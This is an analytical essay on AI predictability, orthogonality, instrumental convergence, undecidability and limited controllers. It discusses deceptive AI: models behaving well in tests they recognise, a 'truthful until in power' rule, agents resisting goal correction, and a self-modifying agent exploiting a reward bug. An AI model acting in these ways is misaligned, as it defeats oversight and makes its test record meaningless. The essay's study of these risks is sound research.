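# Does greater intelligence make AI motives less predictable, and can deliberately limited controllers stay stable?

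## The two questions and the terms they turn on

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, and much of its theory concerns how a system's intelligence relates to its goals. Two claims about this relation often appear together. The first is that the more intelligent an AI system is, the harder its motives are to predict. The second is that a controller deliberately kept less capable will therefore hold to its task more reliably. The second claim also appears in a series of stories by Peter Watts, in which the builders of a starship give it a deliberately limited computer so that it will stick to its mission for millions of years.

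The second claim does not follow from the first. Even if every clever system were unpredictable, a dull one could still fail in conditions its builders never planned for, or lose control to a cleverer system. Dull systems can also be hard to predict. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) defends a strong version of the first claim, but he also cites the point that an AI may search among options people have trouble imagining while being less competent than a person overall.

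The second claim could also be true and the first false. Perhaps the goals of intelligent systems are predictable, and limited systems are more dependable simply because engineers can check them. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) counts a fixed tic-tac-toe program as fully controllable, and engineers can verify it at the level of its source code. It would remain controllable whatever anyone discovered about the motives of more intelligent programs.

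### Capability and motive

Capability, or intelligence, means how well a system achieves goals across many tasks. By itself, it implies nothing about which goals the system has. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used "intelligence" in nearly this way, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He deliberately left out wisdom and moral insight. He illustrated the difference with a character imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allowed that such a man may well be irrational, but said he could still be a superb planner.

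Capability is also more than one quantity. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, lists some abilities that have a fixed threshold, such as having a model of the world that includes the off switch. Others are defined relative to people, such as finding strategies that people would not have thought of. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre instead divides capability into autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks).

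These divisions matter for the term "limited controller" because someone has to decide which ability to hold back. The term means a system that governs a task or other systems, and that its builders deliberately keep less capable than they could make it. Under Aguirre's scheme, a limited system could still be superhuman at its one job.

A motive, or goal, is whatever a system's behaviour reliably steers towards. The word doesn't imply that the system feels or intends anything. *The Problem*, published by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which plays to win whatever its opponent does.

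### Actions, outcomes and goals

Someone who calls an AI system unpredictable may mean that its actions, outcomes or goals are hard to predict. In a taxi ride, predicting an action means foreseeing the driver's next step, such as which street the driver will take at the junction. Predicting an outcome means foreseeing the end result, such as the taxi reaching the station. Predicting a goal means foreseeing where the driver will try to go, which matters most when nobody has given an address and the driver is free to go anywhere.

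Chess shows how far the first two can differ. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, discusses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So when its programmers built a better player than themselves, they lost the ability to predict its every move. They still knew that it would steer the game towards positions in which it wins.

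A thought experiment from the same entry makes the point more precise. An onlooker assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and a second player picks its moves at random using those probabilities. On any given turn, the onlooker has the same expectations about both players' next moves but very different expectations about who will win. If Deep Blue makes a move the onlooker thought unlikely, it has probably found something good that the onlooker missed, whereas the random player has probably blundered. Forecasting outcomes therefore takes different knowledge from forecasting actions, and a forecast of the outcome can be good even when a forecast of the actions is poor.

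In chess, though, programmers wrote the goal into the program, which developers of current AI models mostly don't do. They adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. MIRI's researchers argue that this process tends to instil "unpredictable proxies" of the target, which were correlated with success during training but may not be later. "It will get what it steers towards" is a useful forecast for Deep Blue because we know its goal, but it doesn't tell us what outcome to expect from a system whose goal nobody knows.

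### Three senses of stability

"Stable" is as ambiguous as "predictable". It can mean keeping the same goal over time, as when a thermostat set to 20 degrees still heats the room to 20 degrees ten years later. It can mean coping with surprises, as when a courier finds the bridge closed and delivers the parcel by another road. Or it can mean keeping control over more capable systems, as when a shop owner who cannot follow her accountant's spreadsheets still decides how the shop spends its money.

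The thermostat is excellent only in the first sense. If someone leaves a window open, it keeps the heating on while the heat escapes, and it controls nothing more intelligent than a boiler. Stockfish combines a rigid objective with great flexibility in how it pursues it, and MIRI's researchers argue that any system able to finish long tasks in a surprising world needs both. If they are right, a builder who limits a controller's capability also makes it less able to cope with surprises.

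It is unclear whether being less capable helps a system even to keep its goals. Bostrom argued that an agent has a reason to protect its present goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He called this goal-content integrity. He allowed exceptions, such as an agent adopting a new goal to win the trust of bargaining partners, or dropping part of a goal that takes more resources to store than it is worth. But a more capable agent is more likely to recognise the reason to protect its goals, so on this argument it would guard them better than a less capable one, whether or not anyone else wanted it to keep them.

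Control over a more capable system depends heavily on the method used. Yampolskiy reports a common division of control methods into capability control, which restricts what the stronger system can do (by confining it, say, or fitting an off switch), and motivational control, which shapes what it tries to achieve. He also quotes the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who thought it might be nearly impossible to control a system that is far more intelligent than its controllers and works to escape. They added that people have one key advantage, since they design the system and choose its goals. A weak controller has a much easier job if the stronger system isn't working against it.

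### Coherence

Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices pursue one consistent set of goals. A person who would pay a little to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice, and juice for tea is slightly incoherent, and after all three swaps would have the same drink and less money.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the idea precise with two conditions from decision theory. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the system prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a system that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If both conditions hold and the list of outcomes is finite, we can give each outcome x a number U(x), its utility, so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the system prefers x to y.

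The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) used a broader definition. He asked people to judge how well an entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of a single fixed utility function, and how far it is free of "self-undermining behavior". A language model could do well by the narrower standard and badly by his if it gave consistent answers about which of two outcomes is better but handled a long task incoherently.

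A narrower measure comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that recurs every time, as when an archer's arrows all land in the same wrong spot. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next, as when the arrows scatter around the bullseye. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

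Error-incoherence measures how a model's errors divide between bias and variance, so it should not be treated as a measure of coherence in general. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition. It also describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which scores almost 1 for error-incoherence although it hardly errs. The score doesn't show what the model pursues when it succeeds. Part of the dispute over whether larger models are more or less coherent is about which of these things to measure.

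Coherence is also different from predictability. Sohl-Dickstein noted that an incoherent system is at least visibly unreliable at every stage of development, whereas a very coherent one with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the error in its goal began to matter.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Two theses about goals recur throughout the debate, and Bostrom's paper gave both their standard form. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent system could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom added some caveats, such as that a very simple system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal. He claimed only that such combinations are possible in principle, which leaves open how hard it would be to give a system a chosen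 goal.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, because some means help with almost any goal. A painter and a baker both need money and a place to work. For AI systems, the usual examples are acquiring resources, continuing to operate and keeping their goals from being changed. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could recognise that it moves energy efficiently without knowing what the energy is for.

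If intelligence and goals vary independently, learning that a system is clever should not change one's guess about its goal. Orthogonality therefore does not support the claim that smarter systems have less predictable motives, though people sometimes cite it for that purpose. Bostrom listed three ways to predict the motives of a superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond human ability. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a known goal, it may have inherited its goals from a human mind that someone copied, or one can work out which means would serve nearly any goal. The last method improves as the system gets smarter, since a smarter system is more likely to spot those means. Any argument that intelligence makes motives harder to predict has to rest on something other than orthogonality, such as the way training instils goals.

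Orthogonality is no friendlier to the limited controller. Low capability does not bring the right goal with it any more than high capability does.

### Who holds what

The main positions are these:

- Yampolskiy holds that people cannot foresee exactly what a smarter system will do, and that they cannot fully control it.
- The philosopher Marcus Arvan, in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, argues that no finite set of tests can reveal which goals a model has learned.
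- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, whose book is the subject of AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), hold that one can foresee a superintelligence getting its way but not which goals training will have given it.
- Sohl-Dickstein suspects that smarter systems are less coherent, which would make the superhuman pursuit of one wrong goal unlikely.
- Mazeika and colleagues hold that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models get larger.
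- Aguirre and the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Yoshua Bengio would each hold something back on purpose: Aguirre the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, Goertzel any intelligence far above the human level in a guardian system, and Bengio agency, the pursuit of goals in the world.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that a weaker party cannot keep control of a much smarter one by force.

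Some of these people disagree less than they seem to. Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and Soares all accept that we can predict that a superhuman chess program will win, but not which moves it will make. Arvan's central argument is about the limits of testing, and would apply even to a model of quite modest intelligence. Hinton's view applies to limited controllers only when they have to use force to govern something smarter than themselves, and not, for example, when they run a power station.

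### Why the kind of evidence matters

Nobody has yet built a system that surpasses people at every kind of task, and, as Arvan points out, no safety test has covered an AI that holds real power over humanity. Because researchers can't observe such systems, they rely on proofs, small experiments, analogies and stories, each of which has a different weakness. A proof covers only what fits its definitions, so someone must still show that a real system fits them. Experiments on today's models provide real measurements, but the results may not hold for far more capable systems. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evolution gave people a taste for sugar, and people went on to invent sucralose, which is sweet and has no nutritional value. Their analogy shows that a selection process can produce such a surprise, but not how closely AI training resembles evolution. A story can show that an idea is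 coherent, but its ending isn't evidence of what would happen, because the author chose it.

Sohl-Dickstein has argued hardest for experiments. He complained that writers on AI risk tend to take a complex system, imagine that one part, such as its intelligence, becomes infinite while the rest stays the same, and then reason in words about what would happen. He argued that fields without experiments or formal proof reach wrong conclusions without noticing. He called his own first test of the link between intelligence and coherence a pilot because it relied on the subjective judgements of a small group of scientists he knew.

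MIRI's researchers reply, in effect, that the experiments people can safely run are the wrong ones, because many important problems do not arise naturally in weaker systems. Arvan goes further, comparing two rules a model might have learned: "tell people the truth", and "tell people the truth until a certain date, when you have power over them, and then lie". Everything the model does before that date fits both rules, so no earlier test can distinguish them.

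The logic is sound, but it applies to every inference from past to future conduct, including the ones people make about their colleagues. Arvan himself recommends that society manage AI as it manages people, with policing, deterrents and incentives. People trust colleagues who have good records, usually with reason, because they think some explanations of those records are far more likely than others. How much a clean test record should count for an AI model depends on whether anyone can rank the explanations in the same way, and on how closely the test resembled the situation that matters.

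## Proofs and arguments that a smarter agent's actions cannot be predicted

Some writers have tried to do without test records altogether, and to prove from definitions that people cannot predict a system smarter than themselves. The shortest such proof is Yampolskiy's. By unpredictability he means that people cannot foresee "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know what the objectives are. His proof works by contradiction:

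1. Suppose a person can accurately predict every decision that a superintelligence makes.
2. That person could make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the superintelligence would do.
3. Someone who can make all the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

For step 3 to hold, the proof must count speed as part of being smart, or require that a prediction arrive before the decision does. Otherwise, a woman with Deep Blue's program on paper and unlimited time would be a counterexample. She could work out its next move with a pencil, long after the game had ended, without being any good at chess. There is also an exception for very simple, closed domains. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person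 who knows the basic strategies, because people can play that game perfectly too.

With those repairs the proof is sound, but it shows only that nobody can predict every decision a smarter agent makes. It allows for a forecaster who is right 99 times in 100. Yampolskiy accepts this, and says that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. The proof also doesn't show that unpredictability keeps rising as systems get smarter. He separately suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system, but he doesn't prove it.

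More importantly, the proof is about how a system will pursue a known goal, so it has no direct bearing on whether smarter systems have less predictable motives.

### Predicting the result without the moves

The usual reply to Yampolskiy is that as a system gets better at a task, an onlooker becomes less sure of its exact actions but more sure of the final result. This is called Vingean uncertainty, and the Deep Blue example illustrated it. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the idea from chess programs to AIs that act in the real world.

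A person can know how a chess game will end without knowing the moves that lead there. The rules determine which positions are winning, but nobody can work out all of their consequences. A stronger player knows more of those consequences, which is why its surprising moves tend to be good.

The same is true outside chess. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. For some of these grids, the only way to find the exact state at a later time is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could still predict the large-scale pattern of some such grids with a simpler model that ignored small-scale detail.

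People who use AI systems often need only this coarser kind of forecast. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) points out that a passenger in a self-driving car can't foresee every turn of the wheel, but only needs to know whether the car will arrive safely. The paper defines unpredictability as the smallest average error that any forecaster could achieve with a given amount of data and computation. Unpredictability therefore depends on the class of forecasters, and a forecaster with more data or computation may find the same system easy to predict.

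Their definition also separates predictability from competence, since a system that is always right and one that is always wrong are both perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues describe six imaginary cars that each complete 62.5% of their journeys successfully. For two of the cars, a forecaster can tell the good journeys from the bad ones using a single fact, such as how much the road winds or how foggy it is. Two others require both facts, and the last two fail in patterns that no simple formula captures. Despite the equal success rates, a sensible passenger would much rather have one of the first two cars, because it is possible to know when not to use them.

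### When nobody knows the goal

The Elo formula, which chess organisations use for ratings, shows how good a forecast of the result can be. If a player has a rating D points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For an engine with an 800-point advantage this gives E = 1/(1 + 10^−2), or about 0.99. Someone who knows only the two ratings can forecast the result almost perfectly, though they could not name a single move.

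The formula assumes that both players want to win. Suppose instead that somebody has tossed a coin and set the engine either to win or to lose, while its opponent plays to win as usual. An engine that wants to lose can simply resign, so it scores 0. An onlooker who doesn't know how the coin fell should expect a score of 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0, which is about 0.5. The same calculation for players of other strengths gives these figures:

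| Rating compared with opponent | Expected score if it wants to win | Expected score if it wants to lose | Forecast if either goal is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 lower | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 400 lower | 0.09 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 400 higher | 0.91 | 0 | 0.455 |
| 800 higher | 0.99 | 0 | 0.495 |

The more capable an agent is, the more uncertainty about its goal makes the outcome uncertain. The weakest player in a game will almost certainly lose regardless of its goal, so someone betting on the game can ignore that goal. But the strongest player's goal decides nearly everything, so a bettor who doesn't know it can only guess.

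This is a good reason to worry about capable systems whose goals nobody knows, but it is different from the claim that capable systems have less predictable goals. The onlooker's uncertainty about the goal is the same in every row of the table, since it comes from the same coin, but how much it matters changes from row to row.

Capability can even make a goal easier to discover. Suppose the strongest player loses its first game. If we ignore draws, the onlooker should be about 99% sure that it wanted to lose, because it would hardly ever have lost otherwise. If the weakest player loses its first game, the onlooker should still be only about 50% sure. Arbital allows for this kind of inference when one short description fits the consequences of everything a system has done so far. That description may well be the system's goal, and one can expect similar consequences in future. But the inference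 is safe only if the system wants the same thing in the next game and isn't hiding what it wants.

Some people expect to know a smarter agent's goals in advance. Yampolskiy quotes an early comment by Bostrom that, since people will create the first superintelligences, they should be able to influence what those systems value. Those values would then largely determine what the world looks like, so predicting the far future might only require working out what values the creators will have.

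Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, object that this assumes we already know the system's goal, which is the hard part. They consider three things a system's "goal" might mean. It might be a summary of how the system behaves, but then one must predict the behaviour before stating the goal. It might be something the system picked up in training, but then nobody can be sure it is the goal the trainers intended. Or it might be something engineers wrote directly into the system, as they did with Deep Blue. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that this would solve the problem, but they think it is a fantasy for the kinds of AI most likely to become generally intelligent.

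They are right that prediction depends mostly on knowing the goal. But the first of their three cases seems too pessimistic, because a summary of past behaviour is often a good guide to future behaviour. The onlooker used such a summary to learn what the strong chess player wanted.

### Undecidability

Other arguments come from the theory of computation. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no checking program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input would harm people.

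Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. Roughly, if such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would stop, and then did the opposite.

Alfonseca and colleagues take any program T with any input I and build a program called HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then harms people if T finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I, so a perfect harm-checker applied to HaltHarm would reveal whether T halts. Because T and I can be anything, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no perfect harm-checker can exist.

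Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result. It shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not even be able to tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

Both results are about programs in general. To apply them to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and so run any program. They acknowledge that engineers can prove some programs correct, such as those for train scheduling. But they argue that such proofs work only for very restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not do its job under those restrictions. They also allow for approximate checkers,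 which would still have some chance of error, however small.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2021), Jaime Sevilla and John Burden mainly argue that engineers need to check only the particular program in front of them, not every possible program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that no procedure can decide which programs behave like calculators, but that people still make reliable calculators.

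Sevilla and Burden also question the assumption about universal machines. Builders could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and even an AI that can run any program need not run programs at random. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but people choose which ones to carry out, usually for reasons that others can understand. Sevilla and Burden concede that complex programs may still surprise their makers in practice, and they regard this as a serious source of risk.

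In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox (2024) developed a separate formalism for traits of machines, such as being moral or contained. He concluded that Rice's theorem cannot in general show whether such traits are decidable, and that it is not necessarily impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is contained. He agrees, though, that a mathematical proof of good behaviour is a very demanding standard.

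The undecidability results also have little to do with intelligence. Rice's theorem applies to stupid programs as much as to clever ones, and the behavior of very small machines can be extremely hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", tiny programs that do as much as possible before they halt. One with only five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps. If undecidability were the main obstacle to predicting AI systems, making them less intelligent would not remove it, though making them checkable might.

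### Systems that are built for checking

Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, not how it is written, so builders can still guarantee some behavior by restricting how they write programs. For example, anyone can check whether a program contains loops, and a program without loops or anything equivalent always halts. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and propose that builders guarantee alignment through the system's architecture. One requirement would be that the system always reaches a final state in a finite number of steps.

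Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this guarantee covers less than it appears to. He agrees that one can in principle check a single, fixed, finite system, although the check may need an impossible amount of computation. But no algorithm can certify a safety property across all finite systems, and he argues that a general AI which rewrites itself might turn into any of them. No algorithm can always tell from a system's present certificate whether its safety will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that a certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped evolving, and he calls such a system narrow. He also rejects using a second general AI to check the first, because the second would need checking too.

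If he is right, there is a respectable mathematical case for limited controllers, since a fixed, narrow system can have a lasting certificate, unlike a general, self-modifying one. But the case has much the same gap that Sevilla and Burden found in the earlier argument. Although no algorithm works for every self-modifying system, builders might still prove something about a particular one, such as a system that can rewrite everything except a small filter on its actions. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such methods and counts them as sacrifices, because each gives up some generality, checking speed or exactness in the guarantee. Most builders would probably accept those losses.

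Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to close the gap with an argument about single systems. They hold that no intelligent agent can know for certain what it will decide before it deliberates. If a simple procedure could predict whether a particular AI would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and know its decision in advance. They conclude that no such procedure can exist.

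Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that the argument shows only that predictions can't be certain. People often predict their own choices with high probability. In one of their examples, a person is fairly confident, without much thought, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument also seems to demand too much detail from a prediction. A diner reading a menu may have no idea what she will order and still be confident that she won't rob the restaurant. Most safety forecasts likewise rule out a kind of action rather than predict an exact one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that, when the stakes are this high, a probabilistic forecast should come with a provable margin of error, and that nobody knows how to provide one for a generally intelligent system.

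### Why finite tests leave many interpretations open

Engineers cannot read a language model like an ordinary program, so they have to infer what it has learned from how it behaves. Arvan argued in Scientific American in January 2025 that this inference can never be reliable. He estimates that a model like ChatGPT has about 1.75 trillion adjustable numbers, and users can put it in an unlimited variety of situations, of which any set of tests covers only a tiny part. Endlessly many misaligned rules, such as his example of telling the truth only until a certain date, would fit the test results as well as an aligned one. He thinks that studying a model's inner workings doesn't help, because researchers can observe those in only a limited number of situations too.

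The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same puzzle in the 1950s about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green, but each also fits the rule "green if examined before a certain date, and otherwise blue", and there is a different rule of this kind for each future date. Nobody expects emeralds to turn blue, even though the rules that predict it outnumber the rule that all emeralds are green, because people rank the rules before looking at any emeralds, much as they rank explanations of a colleague's good record. Philosophers still disagree about what justifies the ranking, but the number of misaligned rules doesn't by itself make misalignment probable.

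Past behavior fits more than one rule for future behavior, and this puzzle doesn't get worse as systems get smarter. Even a thermostat that has kept a room at 20 degrees for ten years also fits the rule "20 degrees until 2040, then off". We dismiss that rule because we can open the thermostat and see that it has no calendar.

Intelligence can enter the argument here, because a system that behaves well until a certain moment and badly afterwards has to recognise that moment, and a capable AI model might be able to. To change its behaviour as part of a plan, it also needs a goal that waiting would serve and enough foresight to see this. Arvan himself adds such a step when he argues that models learn to reason strategically, and that hiding a misaligned goal is the best strategy for achieving it. That is a claim about AI systems, and the logic of induction can't supply the evidence it needs.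 MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites one piece of such evidence, a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, who found AI models that knew when they were being tested and behaved innocently to pass tests they would otherwise have failed.

If a misaligned system is not intelligent enough to recognise a test, and fails each one half the time, its chance of passing ten in a row is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Ten passes are therefore strong evidence that a system isn't misaligned in that way. But a misaligned system that recognises every test and behaves perfectly in it will pass all ten, just as an aligned system would, so the testers can't tell from the results which of the two they have.

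Real systems lie somewhere in between, and a clean test record is weaker evidence the more often they can tell a test from ordinary use. A limited controller may be too simple to tell the difference, in which case its builders can put more trust in the results.

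## Arguments about whether intelligence changes what an agent wants

When tests can't show what a system wants, people sometimes try to infer it from the system's intelligence. Some philosophers expect very intelligent agents to share certain motives, whether moral ones or a practical interest in things like resources. Others think that we can't infer anything about an agent's motives from its intelligence, or that greater intelligence makes motives stranger.

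### Orthogonality

Bostrom supported the orthogonality thesis by arguing that an agent can use its skill at finding means to pursue any end. If he is right, making an agent more intelligent doesn't by itself improve its goals or make them drift, just as a chess program still plays to win on a faster computer.

Someone might object that a very intelligent agent would come to believe, say, that suffering is bad, and would act on that belief. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. Hume's view supports Bostrom's argument, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it, because even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them.

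A more damaging reply is that the thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people move from the claim that high intelligence and bad goals can go together to a much stronger one, and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks it reasonable to suspect that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any other thing it could want.

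Bostrom thought an AI was more likely to have a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than human-like values, because a simple goal would be easier to build in. That is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, but less obvious if developers train the system on large amounts of human writing.

### Whether a general intelligence would revise its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but object to its use in the usual argument that AI threatens human survival. That argument combines the thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They think these two premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

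The premise about goals is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at pursuing a given goal. But they argue that a system would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that this includes the ability to step back from a task and see the wider situation. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who must decide which battles are worth fighting. People have general intelligence and sometimes revise their goals, so a machine with general intelligence might too.

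Müller and Cannon give the example of a superhuman program for the board game Go. According to the usual argument, the program could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could never work out that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider that thought and reject it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. The program needs a standard to decide whether one goal is better than another, and its only standard is its present goal, by which nothing is more important than winning at Go. Similarly, an AI with the goal of making paperclips, when considering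 whether to protect ecosystems instead, would compare the two choices by how many paperclips each led to.

Häggström allows for exceptions in which an AI would change its goal. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the ecosystem goal, and promise it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

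Häggström seems right that wide-ranging reasoning can serve a narrow goal, but his defence is little help in predicting what an AI will do. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip maker couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". That may be the right way to use the word "goal", but someone who had only seen the machine make paperclips couldn't have known which of the two goals it had.

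### Instrumental convergence

Even if intelligence doesn't determine an agent's final goal, instrumental convergence may make some of its other motives more predictable. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it.

Even a modest goal could lead an agent to seek more and more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. If getting more resources has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for them, it would never have a reason to stop.

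Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Predicting what an agent will do requires accounting for such drawbacks, and what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants.

He then asks what one could predict about an agent without knowing its desires. He assigns each possible future a random value, so that every future is equally likely to appeal to the agent and knowing the value of one reveals nothing about the others. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if only one would bring it power.

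He does find that such an agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards choices that give it more options later, and towards keeping its present desires.

A simple case shows why it tends to keep its desires. Suppose the agent will end up with either a or b. If it keeps its present desires, it can later choose whichever it now prefers, but if it changes them, the new desires will make it choose a. It therefore compares three futures:

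- it keeps its desires and gets a
- it keeps its desires and gets b
- it changes its desires and gets a

The agent will change its desires only if it values the last of these three most. Gallow concludes that it will keep them more than half the time. If all three values come from the same random distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent will keep its desires two-thirds of the time.

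An agent can tend to keep its choices open without tending to survive. In another example, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Playing leads to more possible futures, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow also finds no general tendency to seek resources, technology or greater intelligence.

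These results show that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals can predict little about the means it will use. But real goals are unlikely to be so random. A bakery, a hospital and an army have very different goals, but they all need electricity, because each goal takes continuing work in the physical world. People who know that an AI system has a goal of this sort can predict a good deal about what it will seek. Gallow himself concludes that researchers should investigate what desires AI systems are likely to have.

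Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty for the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis assumes that some means promote almost any goal, so it needs an account of what promoting a goal is. Sharadin argues that existing accounts, including the one that defines promoting a goal as making it more probable, don't adequately support the thesis.

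### Whether a capable agent keeps its goal

Keeping one's goal is the supposed convergent means that matters most for prediction. If capable agents keep their goals, anyone who knows what they want now also knows what they will want later. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proved a version of the claim that such agents keep their goals. He showed that an agent would not choose to change its utility function if it modifies itself only when the change increases expected value by its present standards.

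Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the result depends on how the agent evaluates the future. They imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function so that every situation scores 1. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, its total score is then

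1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

which is the highest score possible. With γ = 0.9, for example, the total is 10. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it uses the bug.
- An "ignorant" agent doesn't take into account that changing itself will affect its later actions. It is indifferent to such changes and may make a harmful one by accident.
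- A "realistic" agent foresees the effects and judges them by its present utility function. It leaves the bug alone, because its future self would no longer try to win at chess.

Greater intelligence makes an agent more likely to foresee a change's effects, but it doesn't determine which utility function the agent uses to judge them. A more intelligent hedonistic agent is more likely to find the bug, so its goal is less secure. A realistic agent keeps its goal, but it will also resist designers who want to correct a mistake they made. A deliberately limited system has fewer ways to alter itself, but it is also less likely to notice when it is about to do so.

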